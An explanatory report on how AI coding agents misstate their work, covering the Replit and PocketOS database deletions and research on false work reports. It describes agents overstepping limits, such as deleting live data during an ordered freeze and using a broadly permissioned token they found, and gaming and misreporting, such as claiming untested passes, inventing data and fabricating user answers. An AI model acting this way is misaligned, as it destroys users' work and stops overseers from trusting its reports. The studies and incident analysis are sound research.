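Communication also takes time away from the work. In Collaborative Gym's simulated condition, which limited each session to 30 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered 99% of travel plans when it worked alone and 68% when it worked with a simulated user. When the researchers added a stage in which the agent first decided whether to act, send a message or wait, its delivery rate with the simulated user rose to 94%. The same change did not improve GPT-4o's delivery rate on that task. Later researchers have used Collaborative Gym to try other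 remedies. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) adds a version in which the agent has to communicate before it acts, and *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) reports that a new training method raised delivery rates by 5.5 percentage points for a small model and 2.2 for a larger one.

Despite these faults, the real users in Shao and colleagues' study usually preferred the joint result to that of an agent working alone. They chose the joint result for 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. The comparison somewhat favours the teams, because the agent working alone had only the user's first request to go on and the judges had helped to make the joint result. But much of a partner's value is being able to supply what the first request left out.

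Between 21% and 32% of users' actions were work on the task itself, such as searching for flights or editing the text, rather than messages to the agent. The share was highest for related-work sections, where users often had expertise and firm views. Doing part of the work takes effort, but it gives people some direct knowledge of it that does not depend on the agent's reports.

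## The Replit database deletion and the agent's false account of it

Jason Lemkin left almost all of the work on an app to an AI agent, so most of what he knew about the work came from the agent's messages. Lemkin is a venture investor who founded SaaStr, which runs a community and events for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he spent about nine days making the app for SaaStr with Replit, an online service whose agent writes, tests and publishes software from a user's description, a way of working called vibe coding. Replit promoted the service partly to people who can't program, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) mentions a promotion about an operations manager "with 0 coding skills".

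Lemkin posted about the project on X as it went along. Those posts, with his screenshots of the agent's messages, are the main evidence of what happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed part of what Lemkin reported.

### From the freeze to the rollback

The false reports began before the deletion was discovered. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained on 17 July that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day". He wrote that it had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test, which checks one small part of a program. The Register dates the complaint a day later, perhaps because of time zones.

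Lemkin had also told the agent "NO MORE CHANGES", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. This freeze was only a written instruction. Replit had no setting to enforce it, and according to the account on Lemkin's own site, SaaStr, a true freeze was impossible on the service.

During the freeze, the agent wiped the app's production database, which held its real data. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. Lemkin seems to have suspected the deletion before he was sure of it, because he warned in one post of "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since his last session. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission (Fortune, 2025).

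The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. Replit's rollback function returns an app to an earlier saved state, but the agent wrote that rollbacks did not cover databases and that it had destroyed all versions of this one. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but Lemkin's post credits the rollback. The posts about the deletion and the recovery are both dated 18 July in the copies that SFist (2025) and LatestLY embed, so he apparently had the data back within a day of announcing its loss.

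| Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin and Masad |
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze | Lemkin, with screenshots in which the agent acknowledged it |
| The agent invented data and misreported a test | Lemkin |
| The agent wrote that the data could not be restored | Lemkin; Masad said the agent had lacked the right internal documents, which fits |
| A rollback restored the data | Lemkin; Replit's documentation described such a function |
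| The agent acted because it "panicked" | Only the agent, in a message it wrote afterwards |

Some details changed in the retelling. SFist wrote that the agent fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion. But Lemkin had already complained, before he announced the deletion, that fake data and reports were hiding bugs. SaaStr says Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but in The Register's report, the eleven warnings appear to concern a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created.

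### What the false account added to the damage

The deletion left Lemkin without his live data for a short time, but the agent's false statement about recovery could have made the loss permanent. SaaStr says it "nearly prevented data recovery". A user who believed the agent would probably have started rebuilding about 2,400 records by hand. A rollback discards every change made since the saved state, so the longer the user spent rebuilding, the more work a rollback would have erased.

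Lemkin could see for himself that a database was empty, but he was much less likely to notice the agent's earlier false reports, such as a misreported test, and he might have published an app with faults he thought the agent had fixed. He had paid $607.70 in extra charges over the project's first three and a half days, and the false reports made it hard to tell how much of the work done in that time was sound.

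Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim about rollbacks against Replit's introductory documentation. The Stack pointed out that, according to this documentation, a rollback also reversed database changes. The documentation was an independent source within reach, like the Loran-C receiver on the Royal Majesty. But a customer can reasonably expect a company's own agent to give correct information about its product.

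Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That would explain why it claimed that rollbacks did not cover databases, but not why it claimed to have destroyed every version, since that claim was about its own actions. A cover-up doesn't explain the second claim well either, because the claim made the damage sound worse than it was. More likely, the model produced a plausible next message in a conversation about a disaster. Torsten Volk, an analyst, told TechTarget that a model "just predicts what 'sounds right'".

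The claim that the database could not be rolled back was still appearing after the data had been recovered. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* reported Masad's response, which came after the rollback had worked, but the article's list of key points still says the agent deleted the database without "a rollback option". An AI tool had drafted that list from the article.

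### Which remedies dealt with which problem

On 20 July, Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced several changes. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

| Replit's change | Effect on the deletion | Effect on the false account |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases for development and production | Would have prevented it | None |
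| A planning mode in which the agent cannot change the code | Would probably have prevented it, if Lemkin had stayed in that mode | None |
| Access for the agent to Replit's documentation | None | Might have prevented the claim that rollbacks did not cover databases |
| Clearer controls for restoring an app | Would have made it easier to reverse | Would have exposed the claim about rollbacks, but not the false test reports |

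The most important change was separating the test database from the live one. Replit apps had used a single database for both testing and live customer data, which Lemkin had not realised. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that month that the separation was available in beta. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent connects to the development database and reads live data through a read-only copy, so the same destructive command would now wipe test data.

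The restore controls did the most to make the agent's claims checkable. Before a rollback, Replit now shows a list of what it will affect, including a checkbox for the database. A user who opened that window would see that the agent was wrong. Replit says production databases have a separate recovery method that can return them to any point in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on the customer's plan. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback also discards the later conversation with the agent, so a user who wants to keep the agent's false statements as evidence would need to copy them first.

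None of these changes would have shown Lemkin whether the unit test had passed or which records the agent had invented. To find out, he needed the test's actual output and a record of where each database entry came from. SaaStr asked for a log of every action an agent takes, which it said vibe coding services still lacked. Researchers have since built file systems that can undo an agent's changes, but undoing a change does not reveal that a report about it was false.

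### The PocketOS confession

Separate databases protect live data only if the agent cannot reach that data. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a staging environment, a separate copy of its system for testing. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave a routine task there to a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Notebookcheck reports that the agent's credentials did not match and that it looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, instead of asking what to do. It then deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. According to the AI Incident Database, the deletion happened on 24 April 2026 and the token had broad permissions.

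Crane, writing as lifeof_jer, said in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single command deleted the production database and the volume's backups in nine seconds. The disruption lasted 30 hours, and Railway helped recover the data, according to the AI Incident Database and Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

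When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. News reports singled out the line "I violated every principle I was given," which Financial Radars' *Company Says AI Agent Nearly Ruined It* (2026) put in its first sentence.

A language model writes a confession like this from the text available to it, which usually includes its instructions, the commands it ran, their results and the user's question. The confession can therefore be right about which command deleted the database and which rules prohibited it, and it helps a reader find and check both in the action log and the instructions. But a second model given the same text could write much the same confession without having deleted anything. The model that acted may have some further insight into its own reasons, but the wording of its confession doesn't show that it does.

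The question also influences the answer. Lemkin asked Replit's agent to rate the severity of what it had done out of 100, and it answered 95. Someone who asks for a rating just after losing a database clearly expects a high one. If he had asked whether the deletion was an understandable response to a technical fault, the agent might have defended it.

People take a human confession seriously partly because confessing can harm the person's job or reputation, and an agent has neither. Replit's agent even accepted blame for destroying database versions that still existed. Its statement that it "panicked" deserves no more trust than that false confession. SaaStr nevertheless used the word to explain the deletion, saying that the agent panicked when its database queries came back empty. A log could confirm that the queries came back empty.

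Anything the agent wrote before the deletion, such as a stated reason for looking for the token, would be better evidence of its reasons than its later account, because nobody had yet accused it of anything. The stated reason might still not be what led to the action, though. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need structured information, such as the user's prompts, to understand why an incident happened. Some researchers are training models to give accurate confessions, which could make accounts given after an incident more reliable.

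A confession can also draw attention away from causes the agent had nothing to do with. Crane wrote that the real story was "the systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". The token's broad permissions and the fact that one command could remove the backups help explain why a bad decision on a test system stopped car rental companies from working. Both can be verified in Railway's records and settings. A deletion can also remove such evidence. In September 2026, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files along with their version history, which a developer would normally use to find out what had changed.

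### Mistaken reports and concealment

Lemkin and many news reports said that Replit's agent had lied, but an agent can write something false without trying to hide anything. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, keeps a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. The catalogue uses separate scales for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do, and deception, which is the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions.

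Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level, the agent stayed within its task. Further up, it got around routine security or monitoring, and at the highest level it resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores the incidents within each level. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

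Judging from METR's list of sources, its catalogue includes neither the Replit nor the PocketOS deletion, but the scales help classify Lemkin's complaints. Deleting the database during a freeze was overreach if the agent still had the instruction available when it acted. The agent's claim about rollbacks looks like a mistake, because it lacked the documentation and had nothing obvious to gain. The invented data is harder to classify, because programmers routinely fill unfinished apps with made-up records, which is harmless if everyone knows they are made up. Lemkin's complaint about the unit test is the strongest candidate for deception, but settling it would require the log. If the agent received a failing result and then reported a pass, a lack of information could not explain the report.

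Of METR's 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents. This is encouraging, but an incident would be much less likely to be on the list if the agent had erased the evidence.

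The 25 cases make up 57% of the incidents METR collected, but they can't show how often agents deceive their users. METR included only incidents in which something had gone wrong, leaving out the far larger number of jobs that went normally, and it chose among those incidents. Eighteen of the incidents came from its own tests, where it found more than 100 solutions that cheated and picked the ones that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports a developer publishes about a new model, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other two anonymously. Anthropic's share may be large only because it published more detail than its competitors. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

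A larger collection of incidents has the same problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, and describes them as "not verified events". An AI classifier labelled 17% of them as destructive actions. That is a share of complaints, which mostly leave out the cases where an agent did its job and described it correctly.

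## What coding agents report compared with what they did

Researchers need records of ordinary jobs to find out how often an agent's report is wrong. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset of the same name, with sessions from open-source developers who installed a tool that saves their exchanges with a coding agent, including the agent's tool calls. By September 2026 it contained almost 18,000 sessions and 2 million tool calls. Researchers can use it to compare an agent's final message with its action log.

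These developers chose to publish their sessions, so they are probably keener on agents than most. About 69% of the data comes from one agent, Claude Code. In those sessions, the developers supervised actively, interrupting the agent or objecting to its work on half of their prompts.

### What developers objected to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combined an early release of SWE-chat with a larger set of sessions that developers had exported with another tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They had the language model GPT-5.4 read each session and record every episode in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant and the developer visibly objected. The model produced 29,896 records, then discarded nearly half in a second pass because the developer had not really objected or the conversation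 held too little evidence to blame the agent. Two people checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. The only more common problems were breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). An episode could count under more than one category. In one case, a developer asked an agent to go through a task item by item and confirm that everything worked. The agent reported that all 10 items were in place. The developer's next message was an error report, because the database lacked a column the new feature needed.

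The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not sessions. It comes to about 3,640 episodes, so even if each occurred in a different session, fewer than 18% of sessions contained one.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message developers sent fell, while the share of episodes that involved a false report rose. This share can rise even when false reports become less frequent. For example, if 1,000 messages first led to 100 episodes, 20 of them false reports, and later led to 60 episodes, 15 of them false reports, the share would rise from 20% to 25% although there were fewer false reports. Some of the rise may also come from a shift toward command-line agents, whose sessions are concentrated in the later months. False reports made up 26.66% of episodes with these agents and 20.36% with agents inside a code editor. Within each group, the rise was small enough to be chance.

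Tang and colleagues found that 90.50% of all episodes, whatever the problem, led only to extra effort or lost trust for the developer, with no visible damage to the code or to other systems. This finding is less reassuring because GPT-5.4 assigned the severity ratings, which matched the experts' ratings on only 64% of a test sample. Also, in about 91% of episodes, the conversation did not show whether anyone resolved the problem.

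Correcting a false report can also take considerable effort. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) selected cases from the false reports that Tang's team had found in SWE-chat, keeping those in which the agent admitted the error when the developer challenged it. They followed 286 of these cases to the end. Resolving a case took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the average. These times exclude the developer's reading and thinking between messages.

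### What developers did not notice

A count of objections misses every false report that the developer believed. Similarly, the captain of the Royal Majesty never objected to the second officer's false report of a buoy. The count also misses problems that developers noticed and fixed without objecting.

Problems that are hard to notice are more likely to go uncounted. A developer can easily see that an agent edited a file it was told not to touch, but may discover a false claim about a test only by running the test. The 22.58% may therefore understate the share of problems that are false reports. This is uncertain because other hidden problems, such as subtle bugs, also go uncounted.

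In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit posts into 23 kinds. In 10.3% of the descriptions, an agent had misreported its actions. The researchers then gave 73 experienced users written examples of failures and asked whether the same thing had happened to them. The number of complaints about a kind of failure had almost no relation to the number of participants who had experienced it (a correlation of 0.03). Participants judged misreported actions to be among the failures that are both serious and hard to notice, although only 14 to 17 people rated each kind.

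A survey can capture problems that people noticed but didn't complain about. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, who had used agents for a median of 12 months. Of these, 41% said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. This figure doesn't measure what share of reports were false, since someone who receives fifty reports a week might call two false ones "often", and so might someone who receives five. The respondents also weren't a random sample. The researchers recruited them through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, admitted bots and suspiciously fast answers, among others.

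Only 20% of the respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions. The rest probably discovered missing work by using the software or reading the code, which doesn't help detect actions that don't change it. Even among the respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands, without looking closely. If such an action goes wrong, the agent's report may be the only account of it they read.

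### Checking reports that nobody had questioned

Checking reports chosen at random, whether or not anyone complained, avoids this bias. Yang and colleagues did this in a separate part of their study. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat and took at most one report from each, which gave them 435 reports that described work on a task. One researcher compared every claim with the conversation and the log up to that point, and another checked the result. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

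The share of individual claims that were unfaithful is lower than the share of reports that failed this test, because a report with many claims has many chances to fail. Yang and colleagues also built an automatic detector and tested it on 2,356 claims from this sample. Its reported scores imply that about a fifth of those claims were unfaithful.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, applies a strict standard to agents' reports. One report failed because it described a list with "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button to see further items, which a developer would notice within seconds. Transluce counted severe cases separately and found them in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. In these, the agent oversold its work blatantly or with serious consequences, for instance by putting an untested change into live use.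 In one severe case, a tool for asking the user questions returned no answer sixteen times. Each time, the agent made up the user's answer, and it then saved the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user wrote back to ask where the answers had come from.

The rate for the same collection of sessions can therefore be "more than a third" or "about one in fifty", depending on how bad a statement has to be to count. Transluce used a language model to judge the statements and a second model to challenge the severe judgements, and people spot-checked the results. The rate was only 0.1% in Transluce's own coding sessions, so SWE-chat may not be a good guide to other workplaces.

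False reports of success were also rare in small, controlled tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes short coding jobs that each had a proper solution and a shortcut that only looked finished. In 12 attempts, most of the 14 combinations of model and software never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. These tests covered only one fault in a small project with a one-line instruction, and an agent in a real session has more work to describe and more ways to describe it wrongly.

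Some agents also write for people who never saw the session. A pull request is a proposal to change a software project, with a description for the person who decides whether to accept it. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), Gong, Pinna and colleagues compared the descriptions of 23,247 agent-written pull requests with the actual changes. They found a serious mismatch in 406, or 1.7%.

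They used a formula to find the mismatches. It bases 40% of the score on whether the kinds of file mentioned in the description really changed, 30% on whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, and 30% on whether its wording fits the type of task. A description that mentions new tests loses points if no test file changed. But a description of a bug fix can score well even if the fix doesn't work, so the formula misses most false claims about outcomes. Two researchers also read 600 pull requests and identified mismatches of the kind the formula was meant to catch. The formula found only 55% of these, and about a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were false alarms.

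Gong and colleagues then read and classified 432 pull requests with partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions. In 45.4%, the main fault was that the description claimed changes that were not in the code. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes.

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the others. They may have noticed the false descriptions, but they would also have rejected a pull request because the promised code was missing. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 pull requests with serious mismatches, and reviewers accepted 3.4% of those 234. Copilot may have announced some of these jobs and never finished them. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which describe planned work rather than completed work.

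Long jobs may also be harder for agents to summarise. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared agents with people using text similarity. The agents were better than people at describing a single commit (one saved set of changes) but worse at summarising a whole pull request.

### How much of the work a report covers

A coding agent's report can be accurate but leave out the agent's edit to the refund code. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) tried to measure how much agents leave out, and whether their reports more closely match what they did or what they had planned to do. They used 5,851 SWE-chat sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their own sessions from the same collection, so the two studies overlap and aren't independent evidence.

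For each session, the researchers compared the steps in the agent's plan, log and report. The plan came from the agent's statements about what it would do next and any task list it wrote, and the log came from its tool calls. The report was its final message, which a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split into separate claims. The researchers then labelled every step by type, such as reading, writing (including editing) or executing a command.

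Suppose the agent in the online shop plans to read the delivery code, change it and run the tests. It reads a file, edits it, reads a second file and edits that one too. Then it reports that it has changed the delivery code and run the tests. The three lists are:

- Plan: read, write, execute
- Log: read, write, read, write
- Report: write, execute

Two of the measures use the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that two lists share in the same order, with other steps allowed in between. The LCS of the plan and the log is "read, write", which has a length of 2.

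| Measure | Calculation | In the example | Mean in SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ steps in the plan | 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 | 0.357 |
| Omission | 1 − logged actions that match a claim ÷ all logged actions | 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 | 0.906 |
| Recoverability | 2 × correctly guessed steps ÷ (guessed steps + logged actions) | 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 4) = 1/3 | 0.202 |
| Repair | LCS(report, plan) ÷ claims − LCS(report, log) ÷ claims | 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.105 |

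Divergence is zero when the agent carried out every planned step in the planned order. Omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to. To measure recoverability, the researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent must have taken. In the example, the model would list "write, execute" and get one step right. Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

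An average omission of 0.906 means that a report referred to only about one action in eleven. Most of this omission follows from how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match at most one action, so four claims about 59 actions leave at least 55 unmatched, an omission of at least 0.93. The median omission was 0.949, which is what a report on 59 actions would score if three claims each matched a different action.

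A good summary can therefore score badly. If the agent reports, "I corrected the delivery charge in all twelve files that use it," the claim matches one edit and the other eleven count as omitted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report has to be shorter than a log, but they care about how much shorter it is and what it leaves out. Omission measures only how much shorter it is. It counts an unreported edit to the refund code the same as an unreported ninth search for the word "delivery", though few developers want to hear about the search.

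To check whether reports leave out important actions, researchers first have to decide which actions are important. Commands that are hard to undo would be a good place to start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 of them in the logs, including forced overwrites of shared code and deletions of whole folders, and researchers could check how many of these the agents mentioned. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* similarly counts the runs in which an agent executed a destructive command and never reported it.

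Short reports also limit the recoverability score. If the model lists one step for each of four claims, and all four are right, its score against a log of 59 actions is 8 ÷ 63, or 0.127. The median score was 0.143. The researchers also told the model not to add steps that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. A developer reading the same report would assume, usually correctly, that the agent had opened a file before editing it. The average score of 0.202 is therefore a poor guide to how much a person can work out from a report.

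Reports left out about as much when the work went well as when it went badly. The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code. The paper's abstract describes this as no difference, although the analysis shows a small one that is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference is too small for a developer to treat an incomplete report as a warning sign.

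### Reports that resemble the plan

The repair measure draws on Lucy Suchman's 1987 argument that plans guide people's actions only loosely, and that people make what they did look planned when they describe it afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether agents do something similar. Agents dropped an average of 27.7% of the steps they had planned. Their reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. Repair had a median of zero and was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three lists. But repair rose with divergence (a correlation of 0.55), and in the sessions that departed furthest from the plan, the reports mostly looked more like the plan than the log.

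If this is right, the agent's report would seem to confirm the plan precisely when the agent had abandoned it. That could mislead developers who read the plan and the report but skip the work in between, as several of those Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did.

Part of the pattern, however, follows from how the researchers defined repair. When a session's log contains the whole plan in order, any series of steps that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log. The report therefore can't fit the plan better than it fits the log, and repair is zero or negative whatever the agent wrote. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a negative median in these sessions and took it as a sign that reports follow the log when agents follow their plans, but the median could not have been positive.

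The highest possible repair score rises with divergence. It equals the divergence multiplied by the number of planned steps and divided by the number of claims, up to a limit of 1. In the online shop, the maximum is 1/3 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.5, which the agent's report already scores. With the study's medians of six planned steps and four claims, the maximum is 0.3 when divergence is 0.2, and 0.9 when divergence is 0.6.

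A higher ceiling makes some rise in scores likely, though not certain, even if agents ignore their plans when they write reports. The researchers checked whether the lengths of the three lists could explain the result, and adjusting for them hardly changed it. But that adjustment does not remove the ceiling's effect, because the ceiling depends on divergence itself. A better check would pair each plan and log with a report from a different session. If repair rose almost as steeply with these mismatched reports, little of the rise could be due to agents paying attention to their plans.

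The step types are also too broad to show whether a report is true. In one session, the agent searched the text of some test files and then reported that all tests passed. The researchers label both searching files and running tests as "execute", so a false claim about tests can make a report appear to match the log more closely.

### Claims without an action behind them

That session is one of several examples that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand. In the second example, to "push" changes means to upload them to a shared copy of the project.

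| The agent's claim | What the log shows | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Twelve actions that read files or searched test files, and no command that runs tests | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Some reading, three edits and a check of which files had changed, but no push | No |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspected an automated check, and some reading, but no new pull request | No |
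| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Yes |

The researchers checked 99 claims in this way and found no supporting action for 63. This 64% rate can't be applied to agents' claims in general, because the 99 were not a representative sample. The researchers had first used simple rules to match claims with actions, for example when a claim named a file that appeared in the log. These rules settled 45% of the claims, and the researchers passed the harder ones to a language model. They chose the 99 from this harder group to cover each of the model's possible verdicts.

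The human check was meant to test the model, which did badly. The model marked 66 of the 99 claims as supported, while the human check found support for only 36. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. This is a warning for other studies that use a model to judge reports, since a lenient judge will make agents look more accurate than they are.

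An unsupported claim can still be true. The tests in the first example might have passed if the agent had run them, and an agent that claims to have "added 62 new tests" may have written them all in one edit. But the agent reports guesses and results in the same words, so the developer can't tell from the wording which is which.

Claims like these are easy to expose by opening the log, because the test command or the push is missing. Yang and colleagues found that most false claims are harder to catch. They classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a challenge. Only 13 were wrong about whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what that action had changed. In 235 (69.3%), the agent had overstated what its work achieved. The sample includes only errors that a developer caught and an agent admitted, so the proportions may differ for errors that nobody caught. Still, they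 suggest that agents seldom invent work and more often overstate the results of work they did.

In one of these sessions, a developer wanted an agent to resolve the conflicts in a pull request. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." The log showed the merge, the tests and a successful push, but the agent had pushed to the project's main repository instead of the contributor's own copy, which the pull request took its code from. The developer found out because the pull request still showed conflicts.

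In another session, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt. A third agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but its result listed an older version of the software, and the version with the fix had not yet started.

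## Coding tools whose displays hid or misstated the state of the work

An action log may record that an agent pushed its work to the wrong place, but many developers open the log only if something on the screen makes them suspicious. The coding tool's designers decide what appears on that screen. In early 2026, a change to one popular tool led to a public argument about how much of an agent's work the tool should show.

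### The missing file names in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in a text-only window called a terminal, where it used to name the files it was reading. In version 2.1.20, released on 27 January 2026, Anthropic replaced the names with lines such as "Read 3 files". Anthropic (2026) did not announce this change in its release notes, which mention only that the condensed lines would now begin with "Reading" during the work and "Read" afterwards.

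Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, gave Anthropic's reasons for the new display on the forum Hacker News on 11 February. When the product was new, its model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. A year later, it could run for minutes, hours or even days, and it made far more tool calls per session. Users often complained that the output was overwhelming. Terminals add to the problem because they have little space and only one font size, and some draw text slowly. Cherny wanted to show the most relevant information and let users open the rest. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for more than a month, and he wrote that most users preferred it, but gave no figures.

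The developers who objected wanted to see the file names so that they could stop the agent early when it went wrong. One chief technology officer explained that in a large company's code, files with "payment" in their names may belong to unrelated parts of the business, and that at least once a day an agent looked in the wrong part. The officer could catch this by seeing the file names in the first three seconds, and was then happy to switch to another session. Another developer had often interrupted the agent to give it more context after seeing what it was reading. A count of files doesn't help with either task. In the online shop, the display would show "Read 3 files" whether the agent had opened the delivery code or the refund code.

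Anthropic's staff once supervised the agent in much the same way. Cat Wu told the programmer Simon Willison about reading every permission prompt carefully in the early days, and often denying permission in order to ask whether the agent had checked a particular file.

The change was hardest on a developer who uses a screen reader, software that speaks the text on a screen. This developer has to listen to every line in order and can't skim a long display as sighted users can. The old display was a usable middle ground that showed file names and search phrases but little else, and after the change the developer had to choose between "no information" and "all information".

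Cherny's solution was to make verbose mode show much less than before. It would show file names but not the model's thinking or the output of hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in a session. The next release would also leave out the full output of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its job. Cherny had to explain this several times because people kept assuming that verbose mode would show them too much text. Keeping the old name for a new behaviour invited a kind of mode confusion, and one commenter remarked that renaming a button confuses fewer users than changing what it does.

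Both sides had a point, partly because they were talking about different stages of a job. At the start, a few file names take up little room and can save an hour of misdirected work. After several hundred tool calls, such lines can make it hard to spot the one command that deleted something. The commenters had chosen to join the discussion and Cherny did not share Anthropic's evidence, so neither side showed how many people the change had helped or harmed. An unofficial patch, *Show File in Collapsed Read*, offers a compromise by including up to three file names in the condensed line. For longer lists, it shows the last file name and the number of others.

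### What the display shows now

On 17 February, Anthropic partly restored the names. The display now shows the file or search phrase the agent is working on below the condensed line. According to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, this detail disappears when the line collapses. This suits the chief technology officer, who watches only the first few seconds, but a developer who returns later still finds only a count. According to Anthropic's documentation, that developer can click a condensed result to expand it. They can also open the transcript viewer, which Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes. Since March, users have also been able to search the transcript for a particular command.

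On 1 April, Anthropic stopped generating summaries of the model's thinking by default in interactive sessions. Users can turn the summaries back on for future work, but they can't recover summaries that were never generated. The file names hidden by the earlier change, by contrast, had remained in the session logs, and Tessl reports that a developer built a viewer to recover them. One commenter in the February discussion had relied on the displayed thinking because the model would often write that it needed to look at several things and then not do so.

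Some of the condensed lines were wrong. Until 1 April, the summary could count commands that only listed a folder's contents as "Read N files", so an agent that had seen only file names appeared to have read the files. A later Anthropic release, version 2.1.205, fixed a list that kept marking background agents as "failed" or "completed" after they had resumed work. Bugs like these are common in software, but people have little reason to suspect them, and a developer who has learned to doubt an agent's prose may still trust a count or a status label.

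Background agents are the hardest to follow. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code version 2.1.251, released in August 2026, people who follow a session from another device can now watch a subagent's tool calls live if it runs in the foreground. Most subagents run in the background, which is the default, and for these the device shows only a status. Claude Code also has a model write a short status line for each background agent, which has the same weakness as a self-report. The title of Flamerix AI's *Claude Code burns ~15-20% of your tokens on a 3-word status line* gives an estimate of what this uses in tokens, the units of text that models process and customers pay for.

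Since 30 October, Anthropic has prevented users from approving a recently blocked action unless they can read all of it, even if the only problem is that the terminal window is too short.

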